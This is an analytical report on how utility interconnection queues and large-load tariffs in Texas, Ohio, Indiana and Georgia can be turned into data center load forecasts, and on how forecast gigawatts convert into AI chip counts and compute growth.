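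Depending on the category, the developer of an unfinished project may have to declare that it has ordered the equipment that takes longest to arrive, hired a general contractor and a substation contractor, found a customer for the site, obtained local approvals and posted financial security. It may also have to disclose any substantially similar requests it has made elsewhere, which could be duplicates. ERCOT can inspect sites due to start before April 2027.

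Some projects have already fallen short of these requirements because they weren't ready. By August, ERCOT had reviewed 290 technical models and accepted only about 18% of them the first time. These models describe how a site behaves when the grid's voltage dips, so a rejection may be due to poor engineering data rather than a fake project. But a developer without an engineer would certainly fail. Twenty-one developers also asked ERCOT to waive the requirement for a qualifying study, and ERCOT decided not to advance their requests.

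The process stalled in August. On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott told the state's regulators to verify every data center in it, including its ownership, water use and public subsidies, before letting any proceed. ERCOT stopped approving large data centers that were ready to take power. Batch Zero included about 300 data centers. KWBU's *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) gave a larger number because the separate review of community effects also covers sites between 25 and 75 MW. On September 3 ERCOT told utilities which projects it had conditionally accepted and warned that failing any condition could disqualify a project (ERCOT, *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers*, 2026). It planned to file its findings on December 10, a week before the commission meets. Utility Dive reported that an ERCOT official said the study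 itself won't be ready by its April 2027 deadline.

The public information about Batch Zero so far comes from utilities. CenterPoint, which serves Houston, thought 14 GW was likely to be eligible and expected its load to grow by half by the end of 2029 (Walton 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas' 'Batch Zero' large-load interconnection*). AEP Texas reported 41 GW of contracted additions through 2030 that comply with the state's 2025 law on large loads, according to Data Center Frontier. Data centers and cryptocurrency sites make up 88% of that, or 36 GW, which is almost two fifths of the national growth by 2030 that BloombergNEF's chip-based model implies. Some of the 36 GW will surely arrive after 2030, and AEP says the timing depends on available resources.

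Once ERCOT has verified the projects, the list will be more useful to AI forecasters than the queue was, because each entry will have a site, and many will have a builder and a customer. The allocations will be harder to use because they will be limited by grid capacity. If the grid around Dallas has room for 5 GW and developers there have customers for 8 GW, ERCOT will allocate 5 GW, and the other 3 GW of chips may go to another state or run on their own turbines.

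After 2026, state rules will also limit the large loads in the Texas forecast to those with a signed interconnection agreement that meets new state standards. The proposed standards include a payment of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1 GW campus. That is about 0.1% of the cost of a $50 billion campus, so it won't stop a developer with a real customer, but it is a lot to spend on holding an extra site the developer may not use. When the rules take effect, the forecast will probably fall sharply even if nobody cancels a project.

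### The tariffs in Ohio and Indiana

A large load tariff makes big customers commit money, so comparing requests before and after a utility introduces one gives a rough measure of how many developers were serious. The best-known example is AEP Ohio's, which state regulators approved in 2025. It requires data center developers to prove that they can pay, to cover nonrefundable study fees, and to pay an exit fee if they break the contract. RMI reports that data centers had requested 30 GW before the tariff and that developers signed contracts for 5.6 GW of it afterwards. AEP Ohio already had 12.2 GW under contract, so its total came to 17.8 GW through 2035.

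Developers therefore signed for about 19% of what they had requested. Falling demand for AI can't explain the drop, because the large technology companies were roughly doubling their spending in the same period. This is strong evidence that the 30 GW was never a forecast. The other 24.4 GW may not all have been duplicate requests, though. Some developers had no customer and were hoping to find one. Others may have had a real project and taken it to a utility with easier terms, or decided to build their own power plant. Some may have cut a 1,000 MW request to the 400 MW they were sure of, intending to ask for more later.

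These explanations have different consequences for a national forecast. If a developer withdraws a duplicate request in Ohio because it is building the same campus in, say, Texas, national load stays the same and only the double count goes away. National load also stays the same when a project moves or when a developer who never had a customer leaves. The load cut from a downsized project may come back. The drop in Ohio alone is therefore not enough to estimate how much compute the country will have or, without a public register to match requests against, how many of the requests were duplicates.

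The tariff also tested less of the contracted load than it seems, because more than two thirds of the 17.8 GW was under contract before the new terms existed. Large projects do sign on demanding terms. AEP's 10.4 GW contract with SB Energy for one site in Ohio is almost twice what all developers together initially signed for under the tariff. If one customer can add that much, the 19% depends on which developers happened to apply, and could easily have been 10% or 50%.

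AEP Ohio's forecast of demand in 2030 fell by about a third, while requests fell by more than half, so the utility must already have left most of the 30 GW out of its forecast. After the cut it still expected 7.6 GW by 2030, or 73% of its historic peak, but that is less than half of the 17.8 GW under contract. Contracts run through 2035 and customers take years to reach their full load, so an AI forecaster who treats the 17.8 GW as load in 2030 would overestimate it by a factor of more than two.

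Indiana Michigan Power's forecast for 2030 fell further, by about half to 3.2 GW, after a 2025 settlement in Indiana. The settlement set long minimum payments and required customers to get the state commission's approval before reducing their contracted capacity. RMI credits the tariff with screening out speculative projects, which is likely, although the utility may have changed its forecasting method at the same time. The remaining load is still enormous by the standards of both utilities, which is one sign that the tariffs didn't simply drive data centers away.

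### Georgia Power's pipeline

In May 2026, Georgia Power's pipeline included large loads that could draw more than 68 GW in 2032, about four times the utility's record peak. Over 60 GW of that was in "technical review", an early stage at which the customer has no binding commitment and may also be negotiating with other utilities. If every project were built, the utility would add more than 11 GW a year for the next five years, compared with about 100 MW of large projects a year before 2021.

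The remaining 8 GW or less has passed Georgia Power's technical review. That is about twice the nearly 4 GW the utility added to its forecast in October 2023, an increase that Microsoft and others thought was too large at the time. This gives the 2023 forecast some support, but a project past review may still be years from drawing power, and the two figures cover different dates.

Georgia Power now files a public report on its pipeline every quarter, but the totals don't show what became of earlier projects. If a pipeline grows from 50 to 68 GW, perhaps 18 GW joined and nothing left, or perhaps 40 GW joined and 22 GW left, and the realization rates would be very different. Telling these cases apart would require taking the projects in an old report and checking whether each one signed a contract, whether it opened, and how much power it draws. Doing this for the 2023 projects would be more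 useful than another year of totals, because most of those projects should be open or under construction by now.

### Late projects in 2026

By mid-2026 there was good evidence that projects across the country were running late. RMI cites a May 2026 JP Morgan analysis that found more than 60% of the data center capacity planned for completion in 2027 wasn't yet under construction. A data center takes one or two years to build, so a project that hadn't broken ground by May would have to start soon and go quickly to open by the end of 2027. Sightline Climate, a research firm that tracked 190 GW in 777 projects, estimated that up to half of the projects due by 2026 might not be finished by the end of that year.

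These numbers partly measure how many announced projects were never real. Developers often announce opening dates that they only hope to meet, and a project without a customer will always look late. But ERCOT's 220-day figure, which also shows delays, came from loads that utilities were expecting.

Delays matter less for a forecast of 2030 than the headlines suggest, so long as each project slips only once. Suppose developers plan to open 10 GW in 2026, 14 GW in 2027 and 20 GW in 2028, and half of each year's capacity opens a year late. Then 5, 12 and 17 GW open in those years, for a total of 34 GW instead of 44 GW. The missing 10 GW is the half of the 2028 capacity that will open in 2029, since all the earlier projects have opened by the end of 2028. If projects slip repeatedly, or if their owners give up, the gap keeps growing. Sightline's and JP Morgan's figures don't distinguish between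 these cases.

Long waits for transformers and breakers delay projects everywhere, but other causes of delay vary by place. In Texas, repeated studies held projects up, and ERCOT has been tightening its technical rules because data centers that disconnect together when voltage dips could destabilize the grid. In June ERCOT found that four groups of large loads could drop more than 3.2 GW at once. The proposed rules would require developers to check their computer models against tests of the real hardware, which takes time. The governor has also ordered an audit. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports a BloombergNEF estimate that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center load and cost projects up to $15 billion. That is up to about $300 million per gigawatt, less than 1% of the cost of a campus with its chips, so few developers would abandon a funded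 project because of it.

The pause should have little effect on the 17 sites that were waiting only for approval. They would add 6.6 GW over five years, or about 1.3 GW a year, so a pause from early August to mid-December would leave them about 0.5 GW behind schedule. A forecaster using metered load in Texas in the summer of 2027 should allow for that delay before concluding that demand for AI has slowed. The projects behind them face a larger risk because they need the results of a study with no firm completion date.

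### Ways of discounting a queue

Every method for turning a queue into a forecast has to answer the same questions about each project. In general form, the load at time t is

L(t) = Σ Rᵢ × pᵢ × uᵢ × sᵢ(t)

where R is the requested megawatts, p the probability that somebody builds the project, u the share of the request that it draws when full, and s(t) how far it has ramped up by that date. A late start shifts s to the right. Methods differ in which of these they estimate and where the estimates come from.

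The simplest way to estimate how much requested load gets built is to apply a single historical rate. In May 2026 ERCOT proposed one to regulators for its new forecast, based on the share of computing loads expected to start by March 2026 that had done so (*Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast*, 2026). This rate has the advantage of using recent, mostly AI-era projects. But those projects had only about a year to go and were the most likely to succeed, while ERCOT would have applied the rate to projects due in 2032.

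ERCOT preferred to count only the loads in Batch Zero, arguing that the study will produce an actual plan for new lines and that the industry had examined its criteria more closely. This is a milestone method, which sets p to 1 for projects past a certain point and 0 for the rest. PJM screens firm projects in much the same way for the near term. Milestones are good at excluding speculative projects, but they make the later years of a forecast too low, because a campus that will open in 2032 has usually not signed anything in 2026. A planner can reduce this error by giving each stage its own probability, say 90% for a signed contract and 20% for a finished study. Those probabilities are only as reliable as the record of earlier projects at the same stage, and Georgia's totals don't include that record.

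Other forecasters estimate u separately for each type of building. A study completed in February 2026 and posted on the website of ACEEE, an energy efficiency nonprofit, set out to forecast the percentage of authorized load that each type of data center uses. Separate estimates are the most sensible way to account for the difference between an AI campus and a building full of rented racks, but they require metered data from individual buildings. Utilities treat that data as confidential, and few AI campuses have been full for long enough to provide any.

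Even if a utility knows how likely each project is to be built, its forecast will often be far off now that projects are so large. If a utility has 100 projects of 100 MW, each with an independent 30% chance of being built, it should expect 3,000 MW, with a standard deviation of about 460 MW. With ten projects of 1,000 MW, it should still expect 3,000 MW, but the standard deviation rises to about 1,450 MW. These errors mostly cancel across the country, unless a slump in AI stops many projects at once.

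### From a raw queue to a forecast

Suppose a utility has requests for 10,000 MW of data centers that all want to be running by the summer of 2030. Contracts cover 1,000 MW, officers' letters 2,000 MW, and the other 7,000 MW consists of information forms, which is close to the share of the Texas queue with no studies. According to the developers' schedules, 60% of each group would already be running in the summer of 2029. With ERCOT's original method from April 2025:

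1. The utility leaves out the 7,000 MW that has only a form, so 3,000 MW remain.
2. It delays everything by 180 days. The load in the summer of 2030 is then about halfway between the scheduled figures for 2029 and 2030, or 80% of the total. That gives 800 MW of contracts and 1,600 MW with letters.
3. It counts 49.8% of each, which gives 398 MW and 797 MW.
4. It counts 55.4% of the load with letters, or 441 MW.

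The forecast is 840 MW, about 8% of the queue. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the forecast.

| Change | Forecast | Compared with 840 MW |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1,050 MW | +25% |
| Delay of a year | 630 MW | −25% |
| Data centers draw 70% of the request | 1,181 MW | +41% |
| Letters count for 20% | 558 MW | −34% |
| Letters count in full | 1,195 MW | +42% |
| Forms count for 19%, as in Ohio | 1,370 MW | +63% |

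Only 55.4% of the load backed by officer letters was in service. If lateness alone explains the shortfall, the forecast should count such load in full, which makes it 1,195 MW before any other correction.

ERCOT's own choices cover much of this range. The factors it adopted for transmission planning in June 2025 count contracts in full and assume no delay, which gives 1,552 MW for the same queue. For the budget that sets its fees, ERCOT assumed a one-year delay and counted officers' letters at 20%, because overestimating sales would leave it short of money. Those factors give 418 MW, although the fee calculation applies the same arithmetic to energy rather than peak load. ERCOT could therefore justify two figures for the same requests that differ by a factor of almost four. Taking the more optimistic option everywhere, with no delay, 70% use, letters in full and 19% of the forms, gives about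 3,030 MW, seven times the lowest figure.

The assumption about projects that have only filed forms has the largest effect on the forecast and the least evidence behind it. In the Texas queue of April 2026, 321 GW had no studies. If a forecaster assumes that data centers draw half of their requests, every ten percentage points of probability for those projects adds 16 GW, almost three times all the large load operating at the time. Any probability above zero also makes the forecast rise whenever developers file more forms. At 10 percent, the 178 GW that joined the queue in the first quarter of 2026 would have added about 9 GW to the forecast, even if no one had bought more chips.

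## What a forecast in gigawatts says about AI compute

Suppose a load forecast turns out to be exactly right, and 1 GW of new data centers full of AI chips is running on the date it gave. An AI forecaster still has to convert that gigawatt into operations per second. The result depends on which chips the owners bought, how much power the rest of the site uses and how hard the chips work:

Compute = (site power / all-in power per chip) × speed per chip × utilization

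A chip's all-in power is its own draw plus its share of the power used by the server's ordinary processors, memory and network equipment, the power used for cooling, and the electricity lost in the building's wiring and transformers.

### One gigawatt, worked through

The chip figures that Stover and Patria used for the Charles River Associates (CRA) forecast, 700 W and 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, match Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. With the same forecast's multipliers for the rest of the server (1.84) and for cooling and other overhead (1.1), the formula gives:

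1. Each chip needs 700 × 1.84 × 1.1 ≈ 1,417 W, or about 1.4 kW.
2. A 1 GW site therefore holds about 706,000 chips.
3. Together they perform about 7 × 10²⁰ operations per second at peak.

Slightly under half of the site's power reaches the chips, which agrees with *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Two real sites have similar ratios of power to compute. According to EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis had a peak capacity of about 150 MW for at least 100,000 H100s, or up to 1.5 kW each. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s on about 1.1 GW, or about 1.6 kW per H100 equivalent.

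The cooling figure is probably too low for a peak load forecast. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses a default peak multiplier of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. With those values, a gigawatt powers about 647,000 H100s at the biggest cloud companies or 555,000 elsewhere, instead of 706,000.

Utilization is harder to estimate because it can mean either the share of time that chips are busy or the share of their rated speed that they reach. CRA assumes that chips are busy 90% of the time, but a busy chip rarely reaches its rated speed, since it often waits for data from memory or from other chips. Training runs can provide a rough estimate of the speed chips do reach. According to EPRI, training xAI's Grok 3 took about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, which 100,000 H100s would have finished in 47 days at full rated speed. EPRI notes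 that the longest training runs now exceed 100 days, and if Grok 3's took 100, its chips averaged 47% of their rated speed. This estimate is partly circular, because outsiders often estimate a model's training operations from the number of chips and an assumed utilization. At 47%, the 1 GW site would perform about 10²⁸ operations a year, enough for roughly 26 training runs the size of Grok 3's.

Comparisons can also be off by a factor of two if they mix number formats. The H100 performs 9.89 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second and about twice as many 8-bit ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of how many AI chips the main designers have sold, uses 8-bit speeds and expresses them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total speed. Counting in H100-equivalents avoids most of the confusion.

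### A chip that ships in late 2026

The H100 is now an old design. Nvidia has started to ship its newest generation, Rubin, but had not recorded any sales of it by the quarter that ended in July 2026, Epoch AI found. Google's TPUs, which the chip company Broadcom supplies, are a better example of what buyers were installing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000 chips with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, or 2.5 H100s per chip.

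The table assumes that the average TPU in that mix draws either 1,000 W or 1,400 W, and it uses the H100's server and cooling multipliers. The last row applies four years of CRA's assumed growth in chip speed (1.34 times a year) and chip power (1.1 times a year) to the H100, which first sold in 2022.

| Chip | Speed (H100 = 1) | Chip power | Chips per GW | H100-equivalents per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
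| H100 | 1 | 700 W | 706,000 | 0.7 million |
| Average TPU shipped, late 2026 | 2.5 | 1,000 W | 494,000 | 1.2 million |
| The same, with higher power | 2.5 | 1,400 W | 353,000 | 0.9 million |
| H100 plus four years of CRA's growth rates | 3.2 | 1,025 W | 482,000 | 1.6 million |

A gigawatt of late-2026 chips therefore provides roughly 0.9 to 1.6 × 10²¹ operations per second at peak, 1.25 to 2.2 times as much as a gigawatt of H100s. If the average TPU drew 1,750 W, there would be no gain over H100s.

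Chips sold in the same year also differ a lot in how much computation they do per watt. In Epoch AI's January 2026 sales estimates, Google's TPU v6e delivers 1.7 times as many 8-bit operations per watt as the H100. Amazon's Trainium2 delivers 0.94 times as many, Huawei's Ascend 910C 0.77 times and Nvidia's H20, a slower chip made for the Chinese market, 0.26 times. A utility usually has no reason to ask which chips a customer plans to install, so its load forecast doesn't show how efficient they will be.

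### How fast compute per gigawatt grows

At CRA's growth rates for chip speed (34% a year) and chip power (10% a year), compute per watt grows about 22% a year (1.34 / 1.1 ≈ 1.22). CRA also expects unconstrained US data center demand to grow 17% a year until 2032. Together, these rates imply that compute grows about 43% a year (1.17 × 1.22 ≈ 1.43).

The 22% looks low beside other evidence. EPRI and Epoch AI assumed that the efficiency of training hardware would improve by 33% to 52% a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months in computing capacity and every ten months in power, so compute per watt at the leading sites has grown by about 43% a year. This matches the compute growth above only by coincidence. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI supercomputers* finds that performance per chip in leading systems grew by a factor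 of 1.6 a year. With CRA's 10% annual growth in chip power, performance per watt rose by 45% a year.

| Basis | Growth in compute per watt |
|---|---|
| CRA's chip assumptions | 22% a year |
| OpenAI's fleet | about 33% a year |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, training hardware | 33% to 52% a year |
| Largest single sites | about 43% a year |
| Leading AI supercomputers | about 45% a year |

The OpenAI row comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, in which the company's power capacity triples each year while its compute grows about fourfold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that the compute figure was calculated by dividing OpenAI's disclosed megawatts among the chips Nvidia sold each year. The 33% annual gain in compute per watt therefore describes Nvidia's product range and isn't a separate measurement. The figures for the largest sites describe whichever company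 built the newest and biggest campus, and probably overstate the gain for an ordinary campus.

Number format may also explain part of the difference between 22% and the other figures. EPRI's range includes expected gains from lower-precision arithmetic, which lets a chip do more operations for the same power but makes each one less exact. A figure closer to 22% is more appropriate when counting only operations of a fixed precision.

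New chips raise the average efficiency of the installed stock only gradually. If AI power grows by 60% a year, the newest chips become 43% more efficient each year, and operators retire no chips, the installed stock provides about two thirds as much compute per watt as the newest chips. Converting a whole region's AI load to compute at the newest chips' efficiency would then overstate the region's compute by about half.

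### Why chip sales grow so much faster

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months, or growing 2.5 times a year. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Over five years, growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies compute by 98, while growth of 43% a year multiplies it by six. Both growth rates can be roughly right because they measure different things.

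The 17% growth rate covers all data centers, most of which still do ordinary computing. EPRI estimated in August 2025 that American AI data centers had about 5 GW of capacity. All US data centers together draw 20 to 25 GW on average. If the total is 25 GW and grows by 17% a year, while the 20 GW that isn't AI grows by 6% a year, as CRA assumes, then AI accounts for the rest of the growth.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
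|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data centers (GW) | 25 | 29 | 34 | 40 | 47 | 55 |
| Other computing (GW) | 20 | 21 | 22 | 24 | 25 | 27 |
| AI (GW) | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 22 | 28 |
| Growth in AI power | | 61% | 46% | 38% | 33% | 30% |
| Growth in AI compute, at 22% more per watt | | 96% | 78% | 68% | 62% | 58% |

AI compute nearly doubles in the first year, while total load grows by 17%. If efficiency grew by 43% instead of 22%, AI compute would grow by a factor of 2.3, close to the trend in chip sales. The growth then slows as AI becomes a larger part of the total, and by the fifth year AI uses about half of all data center power. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* describes a similar split worldwide in 2030 in one scenario. Multiplying total load growth by chip efficiency growth therefore underestimates AI compute growth most in the early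 years, when AI's share is small.

Epoch AI's 2.5 is also the growth in quarterly sales, not in the installed stock. The stock of chips sold so far grew by a factor of 2.6 in the latest year, so chips from that year made up about 62% of the total. If sales stopped growing, the stock would still grow by 62% in the next year. Taking the 43% as the growth of the stock therefore implies that sales, measured in computing power, will fall by about 30%, ignoring retired chips.

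Chip sales also run ahead of load. Epoch AI counts chips when a customer receives them, and some then wait for a building or a grid connection. If the average wait is six months and sales grow 2.5 times a year, running compute is about 63% of the compute sold. A steady delay doesn't change the growth rate, but if the delay lengthened, metered load would grow more slowly even while chip sales stayed on trend.

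### The utilities' forecast as growth in compute

Applying McKinsey's 70% AI share to the 90 GW that utilities expect data centers to add by 2030 gives 63 GW of AI load. The same share of Grid Strategies' lower figure of 65 GW is about 46 GW.

The growth implied by a forecast also depends on the starting point. EPRI's 5 GW figure dates from the middle of 2025, when the stock of AI chips was growing fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s sold worldwide, which together draw over 10 GW before server and building overheads and about 20 GW with them. If half of that is in the United States, the base is closer to 10 GW, though some of those chips may not have been running yet.

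| AI load in 2025 | AI load in 2030 | Growth in power | Compute growth at 22% per watt | Compute growth at 43% per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GW | 68 GW | 69% a year | 2.1 times a year | 2.4 times a year |
| 10 GW | 73 GW | 49% a year | 1.8 times a year | 2.1 times a year |
| 5 GW | 51 GW | 59% a year | 1.9 times a year | 2.3 times a year |
| 10 GW | 56 GW | 41% a year | 1.7 times a year | 2.0 times a year |

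If the utilities are right, American AI compute will grow by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.4 a year until 2030. That is very fast, but slower than the recent growth in chip sales, a factor of 2.5 a year. The forecast, which many critics thought absurdly high, therefore implies a modest slowdown.

The choice of efficiency figure also matters more than whether the utilities overstated data center growth by 25 GW. Over five years, compute per watt grows 6 times at 43% a year and 2.7 times at 22%, a difference of more than a factor of two, while removing the 25 GW lowers AI load in 2030 by about a quarter. For American compute to keep growing 2.5 times a year from a base of 5 GW, AI would need about 82 GW in 2030 at the faster efficiency gain and about 180 GW at the slower one. Ostrovsky writes that US AI data centers could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue, which is between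 the two.

### AI power that the forecasts miss

Load forecasts miss some AI chips because their owners generate the electricity themselves. xAI brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days by installing gas turbines, according to Ostrovsky, while the figures in PJM's forecast can be 16 months old. When xAI doubled Colossus to 200,000 chips, it relied on gas generators until the grid could supply the 300 MW it needed. Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025* reports that Amazon and Meta have also been developing large gas plants beside their biggest data centers.

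Whether a load forecast includes a data center depends on who owns its power plant and whether the site has a grid connection. Entergy's forecast includes Meta's Hyperion campus, for example, because Entergy will own the campus's gas units. Under CRA's rules for the PJM region, the forecast includes a site that has both a grid connection and its own plant, but excludes a site with no connection. When an excluded site later connects, its load enters the forecast as growth, although its chips may have been running for years. Stover and Patria give the wait for a connection as two years on some slides and seven on another.

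Turbine permits can fill part of the gap. An off-grid site needs spare turbines in case some fail, so CRA assumes 1.67 GW of generation for each gigawatt of load, compared with 1.11 GW at a grid-connected site. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is connected to the grid and has permits for about 360 MW of turbines. Under CRA's assumption, those turbines would support about 324 MW of load, enough for some 230,000 H100s. At an off-grid site, they would support only about 215 MW.

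There is no good national total for off-grid AI, but we can make a crude estimate. According to Latitude Media, Amazon's cloud business added 3.8 GW of data center capacity over 12 months, Microsoft added 2 GW and xAI added about 1 GW. If xAI had powered all of its gigawatt itself and the other two none, on-site generation would have supplied about 15% of the three companies' additions. That share is too high because xAI also uses the grid, but Amazon's and Meta's new gas plants will push it up. If 15% of new AI capacity stays off the grid until 2030, the utilities' forecast of 63 GW of AI growth leaves out about another 11 GW.

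Sites abroad are a larger omission for anyone interested in world compute. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in Epoch AI's supercomputer dataset, and China had 15%. American customers accounted for 47% of Nvidia's sales in the year to January 2025. If the American share of AI compute is between 47% and 75%, the world total is 1.3 to 2.1 times the American total. World and American compute would grow at the same rate if that share stayed constant, but it may not, because companies that can't get power in Virginia or Texas can build abroad. CRA assumes that none of the American demand will go abroad. Forecasts for Chinese sites that use Huawei's chips should also be converted to less compute per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2.

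Converting existing buildings to AI use adds compute with little or no new load. An owner can replace ordinary servers with AI servers, and cryptocurrency miners such as Core Scientific have been converting their sites to AI. A mine that already draws 300 MW could run about 210,000 H100s without increasing its load. If owners converted a tenth of the 20 GW of ordinary data center load in the example above, AI power would rise by 2 GW, or 40% of EPRI's 2025 figure, and the forecast for total load would not change. Similarly, replacing a gigawatt of H100s with a gigawatt of late-2026 chips adds 25% or more computing power. Chip sales include both kinds of upgrade, which is one more reason for them to grow faster than load.

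The forecasts also include ordinary computing, which has the opposite effect on the estimate of AI compute. If AI's share is 70%, McKinsey's figure, about 27 of the 90 GW would be for ordinary computing. CRA's growth rate of 6% a year gives a much smaller amount. Over five years, it adds about 7 GW if ordinary computing starts from an average draw of 20 GW, or 14 GW if it starts from the 42 GW of US data center capacity that London Economics used. AI could therefore account for 63 to 83 GW of the forecast. That 20 GW range is larger than the estimate for on-site generation, so a forecaster should probably spend more effort on estimating AI's share than on counting turbines.

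### Meters and full racks

A conversion from rated power assumes that servers draw that much. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) measured H100 servers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies while the servers trained, fine-tuned and ran AI models, because large cloud companies rarely disclose the load of their facilities. They also cite an experiment in which a server rated at 10.2 kW peaked at 8.4 kW during training, 18% below its rating. Such a server normally holds eight H100s, so its rating is 1,275 W per chip, close to the 700 W × 1.84 in the conversion formula. The formula thus gives approximately the rated draw, which is higher than the peak measured in that experiment.

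The 706,000 H100s at the 1 GW site, then, would peak at about 820 MW. A forecaster who divided that metered peak by 1.4 kW per chip would count about 580,000 chips, nearly a fifth fewer than the site has.

A data center can be full of servers and still draw only 70% of the power its owner requested, which is the utilization PJM assumes. Suppose the owner requested 1,000 MW, about 18% more than the servers' combined rating, and filled every rack. If the servers peaked at 82% of their rating, the site would draw 700 MW. It would hold about 600,000 H100s, but dividing 700 MW by the rated 1.4 kW per chip gives only 494,000. Once a planner has discounted a request to the expected draw, the chip estimate should use measured power per chip, about 1.15 kW for an H100 with cooling included.

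The gap between rated and actual power also depends on what the chips are doing. Vercellino and colleagues cite a study of language model servers in cloud data centers, which found that about 3% of power was spare during training and 21% during inference, when the servers answer users' requests. An operator could use the spare power during inference to run about 30% more inference servers on the same connection, with very little slowing. An inference campus could therefore contain more chips per gigawatt than a training campus.

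These results come from individual servers and clusters. No operator appears to have published a year of meter readings for a complete gigawatt campus, and PJM's readings combine AI campuses with every other data center in a zone. Until readings for a whole campus are available, it seems fair to assume that a full AI site draws 70% to 85% of its rated power at the peak, with training nearer the top of that range.

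### Ceilings, dates and places

Metered load, unlike company announcements, is good evidence of the most compute a site could be running. If a utility meters 500 MW at a campus with no power plant of its own, the owner can't be running more than about 430,000 H100s there, even at the lower measured draw, or the equivalent number of newer chips.

Power estimates also help date a project. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from late 2025, used satellite images and permits to predict which sites would pass 1 GW of total power in 2026. It named New Carlisle for January, Colossus 2 for February, Microsoft's Fayetteville site in Georgia for March, Meta's Prometheus for May and Abilene for July. In Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking, New Carlisle had about 1,037 MW of power for computing equipment, Colossus 2 about 946 MW and Abilene about 824 MW. Multiplying by the usual 1.2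 to include cooling puts the first two well over 1 GW and Abilene at about that level. The Microsoft and Meta sites rank below Abilene, so both would still be short of 1 GW six to eight months after their expected dates, similar to the 220-day delay ERCOT measured for older projects in Texas. Epoch AI's estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so a site close to 1 GW could be on either side of it, and a utility's meter readings would show which.

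The same ranking gives planned sizes for sites under construction. The largest, Microsoft's campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. If the size of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would be about 3.6 GW by then. Sites have taken between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW, so a campus started in 2027 is unlikely to reach 3.6 GW in time. Growth in the size of the largest site will probably slow by 2028, unless one of the listed campuses expands. Total compute could keep growing at its current pace, because companies can build more sites and link them. Utilities and local officials will know about those sites before they appear in satellite images. Load data is most useful here because it ties an amount of power to a particular place.

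### What the chips do with the power

Load data provide almost no information about algorithmic progress. The cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. A data center that draws 100 MW this year and next may do many times more useful work in the second year. Better software could also raise load by leading customers to use AI more, so a forecaster can't tell how much of a rise in load comes from cheaper AI and how much from larger models.

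Even operations per second don't capture all of the improvement in hardware. Epoch AI found that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. An estimate of compute based on gigawatts can at best track raw computing capacity.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much power goes to training new models and how much to running existing ones (inference). OpenAI and Google have reported using similar amounts for each, but EPRI considers the split uncertain and thinks that reasoning models could shift it toward inference. Changes in load over time might give some clues, because thousands of chips in a training run start and stop together, while people send more requests during working hours. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes repeated swings of more than half of the servers' rated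 capacity within a second. But hourly meter readings average out such swings, and an operator can remove the daily pattern by running training during quiet nights.

Load data also can't show which company is using the chips. xAI built Colossus in Memphis to train its Grok models, and Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as its user, but the local utility could have metered the same 300 MW before and after the change. Total load is a weak guide to how much compute the leading AI developers have, because most AI compute probably doesn't go to them, according to Epoch AI.
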